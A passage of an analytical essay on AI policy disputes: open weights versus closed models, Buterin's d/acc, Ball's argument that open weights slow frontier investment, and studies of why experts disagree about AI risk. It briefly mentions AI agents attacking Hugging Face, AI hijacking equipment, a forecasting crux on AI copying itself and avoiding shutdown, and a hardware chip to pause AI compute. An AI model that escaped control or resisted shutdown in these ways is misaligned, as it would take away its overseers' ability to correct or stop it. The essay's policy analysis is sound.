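If the government already had an equally good model, though, it would gain almost nothing from the download, while the small company would get a model it had lacked. Publication would then make control less concentrated. If the government was a year behind, it would gain a year's progress for free and could use it on a vast scale. Buterin's conclusion is therefore more convincing for models that several powerful organisations can already match, and Amodei's for a model far ahead of anything its most dangerous users could build.

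Amodei's answer also leaves Anthropic and a few competitors in the lead, which is part of what Buterin objects to. Outside evaluators could tell the public how these companies behave, but that wouldn't give people in other countries a model of their own if the companies or the US government cut off their access.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin set out an alternative in *d/acc* (2025), which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, and to do so without handing more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims support each other because, where attack is easy, either people live with a constant risk of catastrophe or somebody offers to protect them and then stays in charge.

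His main illustration is an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Researchers publish the new virus's genetic sequence, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Open-source instructions let any modern medical facility make a vaccine within weeks. Meanwhile, filters and ventilation slow the spread. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to shrink the outbreak. It ends in two months without anyone having to order a lockdown.

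Buterin explains d/acc by what goes wrong when people drop one of its parts:

- **Speed without defence.** This is accelerationism, or a decentralised version of it. Some supporters of open models belong here too, in his view, because they spread AI widely but pay too little attention to defence. They may prevent a dictatorship by one company and still leave humanity as a whole at the mercy of its AI systems.
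- **Defence without decentralisation.** People who accept central control for the sake of safety forget that the centre can be the source of the danger. Buterin points out that governments funded risky virus research, which may have caused the Covid pandemic.
- **Defence without speed.** Slowing technology down withholds large benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin grants that such restraint has worked for a time in some cases, including nuclear non-proliferation, but he doesn't think it can last for ever.

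d/acc therefore overlaps with each of the three main positions but differs from all of them. Like an accelerationist, Buterin wants rapid progress, but only in chosen technologies. He shares the cautious writers' fear of superintelligence but distrusts most of the institutions they would put in charge. And he shares the open-weights advocates' wish to spread power, without assuming that wide access makes people safe.

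Critics concerned with AI safety told Buterin that all this might work if superintelligence were 50 years away, but that it might come in about six. He found this the most compelling objection and responded with two policies. The first is to make people legally liable for the harm they do with AI. He prefers to put liability on users, but accepts that many couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend it to companies that develop or host models. He also suggests making owners liable for equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give a hospital or a power company a strong motive to secure its computers.

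Buterin would also place heavier legal obligations on developers who keep control of their models than on those who give up control. This favours open weights, but it also gives a developer with a dangerous model an incentive to publish the weights to reduce its legal exposure, even though publication would make the danger permanent.

If liability was too weak, he would prepare the means to pause computing power for one or two years. In one version, a control chip would stop industrial AI hardware from working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week. The signatures would cover every device or none, so the bodies couldn't switch off one company and spare its rival. But any one of the three could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which would give each body a great deal of power even though the plan is meant to avoid central control.

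d/acc is more useful for deciding what to fund than what to publish. Air filters and secure software are clearly defensive, whereas a model that finds software flaws can help a defender or an attacker. To decide whether to publish it, a developer still has to work out which of them would gain more.

### Ball's argument that open weights slow AI down

Dean Ball, who has worked in the US government and now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a post reprinted by onusoz (2026). Most people expect the opposite, that free models will speed AI up. Ball was writing on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He was surprised that accelerationists liked open-weight models and suspected that they enjoyed how hard such models are to govern.

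Ball's post gives the conclusion, that open models deter investment, without much of the reasoning. Lambert agrees with him and supplies most of the steps:

1. A developer publishes a model nearly as good as the best closed ones.
2. Any company with enough hardware can sell access to it, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it.
3. Developers of closed models have to cut their own prices or lose customers, and they make less profit on each sale.
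4. They have less profit to spend on the next model, and investors who expect lower profits provide less money too.
5. The frontier advances more slowly.

The price difference in the second step is large. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two papers that found open-weight models priced 70 to 90 per cent below equally capable closed models. Ball himself wasn't sure that Kimi K3 was cheap to run, because it seemed to generate a lot of text to finish a task.

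An example with invented figures shows what the argument depends on. A company sells 10 billion units of AI work a year for $5 each. Each unit costs $2 to run, and the company spends the rest on training its next model. Then a free model appears, and the company has to cut its price to $3.

| | Units sold | Revenue | Running costs | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the free model | 10 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
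| Lower price, same use | 10 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Lower price, use doubles | 20 billion | $60 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| Lower price, use triples | 30 billion | $90 billion | $60 billion | $30 billion |

The company's margin falls from $3 a unit to $1, so it has to sell three times as much to keep its training budget. If use only doubles, the budget falls by a third even though revenue has gone up. The company may also raise less from investors. If they value it at ten times its total yearly margin, selling a tenth of its shares raises $30 billion before the price cut and only $10 billion afterwards if use stays the same.

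When use doubles, people get twice as much done with AI while the company spends a third less on building a better model. The word "acceleration" covers both building larger models and spreading existing ones, but these are different kinds of progress. Wider use helps a patient whose hospital can now afford an AI system, while a patient whose disease no existing model can help researchers cure has to wait longer for a better model. Accelerationists who argue from preventable deaths need to say which of these patients they have in mind.

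### Replies to Ball

Lambert welcomes the slowdown. In Interconnects he calls cheaper models and less powerful laboratories "a net good for society", because people get more time to solve the problems that new abilities create and more organisations get a say. He expects businesses to adapt open models to their own specialised work, which takes much longer than signing up for a finished product but may eventually matter more. He doesn't expect the effect to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies.

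Lambert also wants the best closed models to stay several months ahead, so that people can prepare for dangerous abilities before anyone can download them. He should therefore want only limited price competition, because closed developers would struggle to pay for that lead if free models took away most of the profit from it. If closed developers did slow down, the problem would partly correct itself, since open developers save money by building on what others have already discovered and would have less to build on.

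*Open-source communism*, a reply to Ball on Substack, rejects the prediction. It compares model weights to programming languages, which Google, Microsoft and Meta give away without trouble raising money. Google profits from what developers build with its language Dart, and the reply argues that AI companies will similarly profit from their tools, integrations and loyal users. It adds that customers will care less about raw intelligence as models become more alike.

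The comparison works better for Google than for Anthropic. A frontier model costs far more to create than a programming language, but Google can pay for one out of its advertising income, while Anthropic mainly sells access to its models. If free models wiped out the profit from selling access, the companies best able to keep training would be those with large incomes from other businesses. Open weights could then leave frontier development to the biggest technology companies, which people worried about concentrated power want to avoid. Money doesn't guarantee success, however. Lambert notes that Google and Meta were behind smaller developers in July despite their enormous cash flows.

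Another reply to Ball is that sharing science speeds up progress. onusoz made this point by reprinting Ball's post under a sarcastic remark that nothing speeds up progress like "crony capitalist cartels" and nothing slows it like sharing science. Kimi K3 offers some support for the value of sharing. It uses a method for handling long texts that is closely related to one researchers introduced in late 2024, with much of the work done in universities. Moonshot says that this and other changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for its previous model, Kimi K2. If so, a developer with half its former budget could still train a better model than before. But this is a better argument for open research than for open weights, because the gain came from a published method, and a company can publish its methods while withholding its weights, or do the reverse.

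Ball's argument also leaves out the incentive to stay ahead. In the invented example, suppose customers will still pay $5 for a model clearly better than the free one. The developer would then lose $20 billion a year if the free model caught up, so it has good reason to spend heavily on staying ahead. Without the free model or any other serious competitor, it would earn the same $30 billion whether or not it improved its product. Competition from a free model therefore leaves developers with less money for new models but more reason to build them. The shortage of money probably matters more for a company that already spends all it can raise, so Ball is likely to be right about such companies, but he may be wrong about a rich company that could spend more and sees no need to.

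### Open weights as a brake

If Ball is right, somebody could use open weights to slow AI down. Jake Gold, a software engineer in San Francisco, proposed this on 12 September, the day Amodei called for pacing. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asks Amodei to campaign for a law requiring open weights for any model that a company offers to the public. Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on its release day, and OpenAI would have to do the same with Astra. Gold prefers this to evaluators and limits on computing power because he expects large companies to turn complicated rules to their own advantage.

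Gold doesn't explain why the law would slow the race, but a reason follows from Ball's argument. A company that had to give away every product at launch would have little hope of recovering the cost of training it. Gold shares the goal of the cautious, but open-weights advocates would like his measure for other reasons, and his case depends on an economic claim by an OpenAI employee.

The law would be easier to avoid than Gold thinks. It exempts internal and research models, so a company could keep its best model and sell what the model produces, such as drug designs or finished software. It might also serve a few large customers by private contract and say that it had offered nothing to the public. Companies that did this would still make money from their strongest models, while ordinary users lost access to them. And if a company did release a dangerous model, the law would prevent it from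 starting with a hosted service that it could switch off, so anyone who fears misuse as well as speed has reason to prefer a different way of slowing AI development.

### What bond investors seemed to expect

Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, looked for signs of what investors believe about open and closed models. The study covers 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. It compares yields on US government bonds (the yearly return for someone buying at the current price) 15 trading days before and 15 trading days after each release, allowing for the general trend.

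Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open ones. Taken together, the releases had almost no effect on yields. The gap held up in most of Björkegren's checks, although the rise around open releases was sometimes hard to distinguish from the trend. The models' test scores, their distance from the frontier and whether a Chinese company had made them did not explain the gap.

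Long-term interest rates tend to rise when people want to save less or borrow more. People who expect AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, have less reason to save. Investors may therefore have thought that open releases made an extreme outcome more likely. Björkegren also suggests a more ordinary explanation, that open models lead many companies to invest in their own AI systems. That would fit Lambert's view that open weights help AI spread through the economy, and would be compatible with Ball's claim about the few companies at the frontier.

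The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because it doesn't measure spending on AI. Release dates may also have coincided with other news that moved bond prices. Share prices would be a more direct test of Ball's argument. Shares in large American technology companies seemed to do worse around open releases in 2023 and 2024, but the results were too noisy to rely on. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia, which sells the chips for training and running AI, lost a record $589 billion in market value as investors questioned future spending on AI. Ball would predict this reaction, but a fall in share prices slows progress at the frontier only if companies then spend less.

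### What a download leaves in private hands

Ball also warned that a world dominated by open models could end in "full AI communism". If nobody can profit from building a frontier model, he reasons, the state will have to pay for it. He says that while he was in government, accelerationists lobbied him for a publicly funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models cheaply and give them away. Lambert thought "communism" was the wrong word. But a government that paid for most frontier training would have great influence over what developers built, and supporters of open weights who fear concentrated power should take that risk seriously. Several governments could share the cost, or companies that profit from selling hardware could pay some of it.

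Critics on the left make nearly the opposite complaint, that open weights leave too much in private hands. Tim Scott, in an article first published by the news site Truthout, argues that people who download a model get a company's product but no say over the data, computing power and labour behind it. A stricter open-source release would reveal more about how the company made the model but would not change who owns the infrastructure.

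Scott points out that Nvidia leads the market for advanced AI chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the market for cloud computing. All four signed the July letter in support of open weights. A school that replaces a closed model with a free one may stop paying OpenAI and start paying Microsoft for the machines to run it. Large organisations also have the private records and specialists needed to adapt a model. A police force can use the same free weights as a civil liberties group but connect them to databases that the group cannot access.

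The workers who label data, moderate content and evaluate models' answers, largely in poorer countries, gain no more control from a release than the public does. Many have signed agreements not to discuss their work, and some spend long periods viewing traumatic material. Scott makes a similar complaint about the employees' statement on pacing, which contains no requests on these workers' behalf even though safety tests also depend on them.

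Scott is right that releasing weights transfers only part of the power over AI, but he grants that this part can be valuable. Organisations in poorer countries can adapt an open model to local languages and depend less on foreign companies. Being able to switch to an open model helps even customers who never do, because a company can't raise its prices far above the cost of running a free model that does the same job. The market for hosting such a model can be competitive even if one company makes most of the chips. Data workers don't get similar bargaining power from open weights, and would still need labour standards and collective bargaining to improve their position.

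## Temperament, belief or interest: what explains the disagreement

Dean Ball and Nathan Lambert both expect open models to reduce investment at the frontier, but Ball sees this as a problem and Lambert welcomes it. They may value speed differently, but their work may also influence their views, since Ball works for OpenAI and Lambert used to build open models.

People could keep disagreeing about how fast and how openly to deploy advanced AI for four reasons. They may have different forecasts of how capable AI will become, how soon, and how much harm it will do. They may have different values, such as how much future people count compared with people alive now, or how much liberty to give up for safety. They may agree about the odds and the stakes but differ in how willing they are to take risks. And they may have different interests, such as a salary or a reputation that depends on a particular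 answer.

Temperament here means a lasting tendency to fear one kind of error more than another. Some people are more afraid of holding back a cure than of causing a preventable disaster, and others are the reverse. To show that temperament affects views on AI, a researcher would need to find people who each lean the same way on unrelated subjects, such as nuclear power and new medicines, and who still disagree about AI when their forecasts, values and interests match. An anxious tone is weak evidence of temperament, because anyone who expects a catastrophe has good reason to sound anxious.

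### The same odds, different advice

Suppose Asha and Ben are advising a company on whether to release a model. Both think release has a 60 per cent chance of bringing a great benefit and a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that otherwise it will change little. Count the benefit as 1, and suppose both consider the catastrophe eight times as bad as the benefit is good. Release is then worth

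0.6 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.2

so both advise it. They would advise against it if they thought the catastrophe more than 12 times as bad. The table leaves Ben as he is and changes one thing about Asha at a time, using invented numbers.

| What is different about Asha | Value of releasing now | Her advice |
|---|---|---|
| She counts future people, which makes the catastrophe 20 times as bad | −0.4 | Withhold |
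| She thinks it wrong to impose a deadly risk on people who never agreed to it, and counts this as a cost of 0.3 | −0.1 | Withhold |
| She gives the catastrophe twice the weight that its odds justify | −0.2 | Withhold |
| She works for a rival that would lose customers, which costs her 0.3 | −0.1 | Withhold |
| She expects a year of tests to cut the risk to 4 per cent and cost a twentieth of the benefit | 0.2, compared with 0.25 for waiting | Wait a year |

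The row in which Asha doubles the weight of the catastrophe represents temperament. Her beliefs stay the same, and she would still accept a bet at 5 per cent odds, but she worries about that 5 per cent as much as Ben would worry about 10.

Either Asha's objection to imposing risk or her loyalty to her employer could explain her advice, so the advice alone doesn't show whether she is acting on principle or self-interest. It would help to ask whether she would release an identical model made by her employer. If she would, self-interest is the more likely explanation, although she might sincerely trust her colleagues to watch for trouble.

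In the last row, Asha and Ben still agree about the risk of releasing now. But if Ben expects the tests to cut the risk only to 4.8 per cent, waiting is worth about 0.19 to him, so he will release at once. Two people who give the same probability of catastrophe can therefore disagree about a factual question, which is how much a delay would achieve.

### The forecasters who hardly moved

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results of an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover) by 2100.

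Eleven participants were sceptics. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other 11 were worried about AI and mostly worked on AI safety or related research. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

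The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to growing government and public attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

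Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's estimates) and made forecasts on the most promising. The one that would do most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle this question, because the agents would also have to be able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

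Other evidence would persuade only one side. If most experts accepted a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to 2 per cent, while the median sceptic's would not change. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world before they worried more.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at the mental work in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance at 90 per cent and the median concerned participant at 88 per cent. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

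Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining gap to assumptions that go beyond AI. Sceptics tended to think that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to think that many things would have to go right for it to survive. The two groups differ in which outcome they treat as normal. This resembles a difference in temperament a little, but someone who expects survival by default can still be terrified of extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that personality, professional training and social incentives may all contribute, but they did not separate these influences.

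People can also differ widely in their forecasts and still favour similar policies. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another participant thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying as to a 25 per cent chance.

The collaboration had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common each view is. It also took place before most of the progress that now worries people. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI models reached that standard in 2025.

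Superforecasters have since caught up with experts on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a different panel in April and May 2026. Experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, and 24 per cent that it would be comparable to agriculture's. Superforecasters gave 34 and 23 per cent. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's importance about twice as much as experts had. But they were still more hopeful about its effects, with about 70 per cent expecting AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 per cent of experts.

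Most of the dispute may therefore remain even if people agree about AI's capabilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) similarly found that experts forecasting the economy disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less about how fast AI would progress.

### Where people's arguments part ways

A much larger study also points to beliefs about cause and effect. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into its premises, including some the speaker had left unsaid. The study then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

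On existential risk, the models found 7,526 pairs of arguments with conflicting conclusions. The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared and how often it caused a root disagreement. The small share not listed in the table concerns definitions.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
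| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will develop. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good AI systems to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

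The method can detect disagreements about values, which accounted for about a third of the disagreements in arguments over whether AI companions are good for people. But the existential-risk results come from a debate about whether AI is dangerous, a question people naturally answer with claims about AI. A debate about whether to publish a particular model would probably bring out more disagreement about liberty and fairness. Koçak and colleagues also analyse only the reasoning people express, and a guest whose company would profit from fast deployment is unlikely to cite that profit as a reason.

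### What AI researchers want

Asha and Ben's forecast is close to what many AI researchers believe. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI able to do every task better than people would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. Even among researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

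The researchers were divided about speed. Grace and colleagues asked them which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. 5 per cent chose "much slower", 30 per cent "somewhat slower", 27 per cent the current speed, 23 per cent "somewhat faster" and 16 per cent "much faster". Grace and colleagues told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear that rivals would overtake a careful developer. The disagreement about pace is therefore about more than China or competition.

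O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Some 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. But only 29 per cent supported developing AI as quickly as possible and about four in ten opposed it, according to Tech Brew (2025), which appears to describe the same survey. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were much more likely to want fast development. That could be because they expect larger benefits, or because they see little point in resisting.

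Most of the respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source, although the survey did not define the term. Support for openness looks weaker in questions about a specific danger. Björkegren cites a poll in which AI experts were split on banning future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. A researcher can consistently favour openness in general and oppose it for such a model, so answers to general questions reveal little about views on the hardest cases.

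Employers seem to affect some opinions more than others. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much about AI. But 43 per cent of industry researchers and 47 per cent of academics wanted AI companies to get explicit permission before training on people's text or images. Such a rule would be expensive for many of the industry researchers' employers, so the gap should have been wider if interest explained most of their views.

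Beliefs about control seem to matter more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The experts rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who wanted artificial general intelligence soon averaged 3.4, while those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8.

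Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. Reading that research may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read it. Only about a tenth of those invited answered, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

### Little evidence on temperament

None of these studies reports a direct test of temperament. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Luye Bao and colleagues that comes a little closer. It examined whether the views of 2,352 AI scientists were linked to their political ideology, deference to scientific authority and the news they followed. About 41 per cent of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, roughly twice the share among the public. Attitudes to risk should affect this group's views the most, because its members can't settle the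 matter by dismissing either the risks or the benefits. But even a strong link between ideology and opinions of AI would not show whether someone fears one kind of error more than another.

A better test would give people the same odds for an AI model, a reactor and a vaccine, and record their forecasts and values separately. If the same people held back all three, and their forecasts and values didn't explain why, temperament would be a good explanation. If they held back only the AI model, the reason would probably be a belief specific to AI.

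Attitudes to risk clearly matter in principle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that whether the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the added risk depends on decision-makers' risk tolerance, even when the model is too weak to be dangerous. Temperament may also influence forecasts, if someone who dreads catastrophe spends years looking for ways it could happen. Studies that classify people's stated reasons would then count part of temperament's effect as belief.

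### People and companies that changed position

When someone changes position, the timing can help distinguish between these explanations. Bostrom reached nearly opposite conclusions about delay by counting different people's lives, so values explain that change well. Changes in a company's position are harder to explain because new evidence and new commercial pressures often arrive together.

OpenAI has changed direction on openness twice. When it started in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code, and it released its first language model openly. From GPT-3 onwards, it kept its models' weights secret. The company had described fears of misuse, but according to Björkegren, some observers pointed out that the secrecy began as the models became commercially useful. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published R1, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the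 wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights that August.

OpenAI's worst-case tests gave it evidence that the release would add little danger, which probably made the release acceptable to the company. But such evidence may not give a company a reason to give a model away. DeepSeek's success probably gave OpenAI a competitive reason to do so, though OpenAI kept its strongest models closed.

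In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Somebody leaked the weights a week later, and Meta tried to get copies taken down. That July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer, and pointed out that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

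Safety alone does not convincingly explain Meta's retreat from open weights, given the missing safety assessment that Özcan and colleagues complained about. Meta was spending heavily on a new superintelligence laboratory, and the more a company spends on a model, the more it loses by giving it away. The retreat was also only partial, since Meta signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights.

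Amodei's change of position is the easiest to explain by evidence. He thinks the models of 2023 were too simple for a pause to have been useful, and both of his reasons for pacing date from 2026. Someone who always wanted to slow down when a delay would improve safety the most could have opposed the pause and supported pacing without changing their values or temperament.

But he gave this explanation after the fact, and it would be more convincing if he had said in 2023 which developments would change his mind. Anthropic was also among the leaders by 2026, and a slowdown that applies to everyone helps a leader keep its place. On the other hand, delaying Mythos cost the company money, and the evaluators it has let in could embarrass it. If Anthropic fell well behind and Amodei still asked for the same limits, self-interest would be a much weaker explanation.

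## How each side describes the others

Accelerationists, cautious writers and supporters of open weights all attribute one another's views to money, ideology or fear. They often combine a claim about motive with a claim about fact. For example, someone who says that Anthropic wants rules in order to hurt its competitors is guessing at Anthropic's reasons and also predicting that the rules would hurt those competitors. The prediction could be right even if the guess is wrong, so it needs its own evidence.

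### Where the labels came from

Most of the labels began as criticism. In the 2000s "doomer" meant someone who expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down civilisation, and people later applied it to anyone who fears AI will end humanity. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", is e/acc slang for someone who wants to slow technology down. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised "accelerationism" in 2010 as a name for a line of French thought he opposed, but the founders of e/acc chose the name for themselves.

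The label "doomer" covers people with very different views. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). A researcher who puts it at 5 per cent and wants a month of tests may get the same label.

### Accelerationists and the cautious

In mid-September 2026 a Pentagon account on X called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Such attacks imply that worry about AI is a cover for left-wing politics. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left. But many people who worry about AI have never belonged to the movement, and a researcher's politics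 don't affect whether an AI agent can break into a hospital's computers.

Cautious writers accuse accelerationists of recklessness and of buying influence. In August 2025 the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that Leading the Future, a political action committee, aimed to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the committee had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026, including $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate responsible for New York's AI safety law. The spending against Bores fits Hashim's description, but the committee also spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which is hard to explain if it opposes every rule. "Reckless" poorly describes accelerationists who have weighed the risk and concluded that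 delay would kill more people, even if they have weighed it badly.

### Charges about open weights

Accelerationists seldom attack supporters of open weights, though Ball did in July with his remark about "AI communism". He guessed that people liked open models because they were hard to govern. His separate prediction about investment is plausible for some companies.

Cautious critics of open release complain of proliferation, a word borrowed from nuclear policy. Amodei made a version of this complaint on 27 July, arguing mostly that nobody can monitor or withdraw published weights, which is true. Other critics look at who pays people to praise open release. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November, traced tracking links in posts on X and concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote AI-related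 articles, including Nvidia's letter on open weights. The links are good evidence that a marketing company called Urban Legend organised the campaigns, but weaker evidence about who hired it. Nvidia gains when more people need chips to run their own models, but that doesn't affect whether an open model helped Hugging Face understand its attackers.

Supporters of open weights often say that closed laboratories present monopoly as safety. On 15 September, Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, similarly accused AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restricting smaller rivals. An essay republished the same day, Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) ("Who is making us anxious about AI"), cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing page, which warned that AI had become dangerous and also set a price of $125 per million output tokens for 12 selected organisations. Huxiu also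 notes that Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so early access may have earned it little. The claim about rivals is partly right, since Amodei's testing rule would burden a newcomer at the frontier and could block the strongest open models.

Open-weights advocates also criticise people who race with good intentions. Buterin's November essay against Plan C did so without accusing the plan's supporters of greed. His prediction that responsible companies would end up racing one another has some support. Alexander recounts that Amodei, then at OpenAI, told a podcast in 2017 that he feared an arms race and hoped companies would cooperate. Nine years later, Amodei was running one of the leading competitors.

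### The regulatory capture charge

Critics most often accuse the cautious side of regulatory capture. On 14 September Bass (2026), a commentator on X, wrote that Anthropic had built "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off". He says the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, and he values them at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. The foundation supports organisations that fund METR, so Bass concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

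The chain of payments Bass describes does not support that conclusion. An employer can stop paying an employee, but Anthropic has no say over what a foundation does with its shares. A weaker claim is reasonable. METR's funders would lose money if Anthropic collapsed, so METR may hesitate to publish something that would ruin the company. METR's critical October review of Anthropic is some evidence that any such hesitation has limits.

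Alexander answers the broader claim that companies invented the danger for profit by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. He also links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in which Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence.

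This is strong evidence that Amodei did not make up his fears to sell Claude. It doesn't settle whether the rules he now proposes would favour Anthropic, because a sincere company can still capture its regulator. A company that believes in its own safety procedures will naturally suggest them as the national standard, and it has already paid for them. Checking a rule for regulatory capture means looking at who sets the thresholds, who pays the testers and what compliance costs a competitor.

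### Self-interest and trust

An accusation of self-interest, even if true, does not refute an argument whose steps other people can check. Anthropic gained enormous publicity from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof still passed the checking programs. Outsiders do, however, have to take the company's word for how well it monitors its own models, because they cannot see most of the evidence.

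A calculation with invented numbers shows how much someone's vested interest should matter when others rely on their word. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that any expert would warn about a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how confident the listener should be that the model is dangerous after hearing a warning.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if there is no danger | Listener's confidence afterwards |
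|---|---|---|
| An expert whose company profits from alarm | 60% | 27% |
| An expert with nothing at stake | 10% | 69% |
| An expert who loses money by speaking | 2% | 92% |

A warning from an expert with a financial interest does little to change a listener's mind, though it doesn't make danger any less likely. Reassurance from such an expert is just as unpersuasive. Yann LeCun says he isn't worried about extinction, and Alexander points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company.

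On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic over the danger of AI, two months before his shares were due to vest. Giving up that money shows he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, but calls him a "long-time AGI doomer" who feared AI before he joined the industry and timed his exit with help from like-minded activists. If Goertzel is right about the earlier beliefs, Coxon's reasons could still be correct, but his resignation is weaker evidence of what he saw inside the company, since he might have given the same warning even if nothing alarming had happened there.

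### Karpf on Amodei

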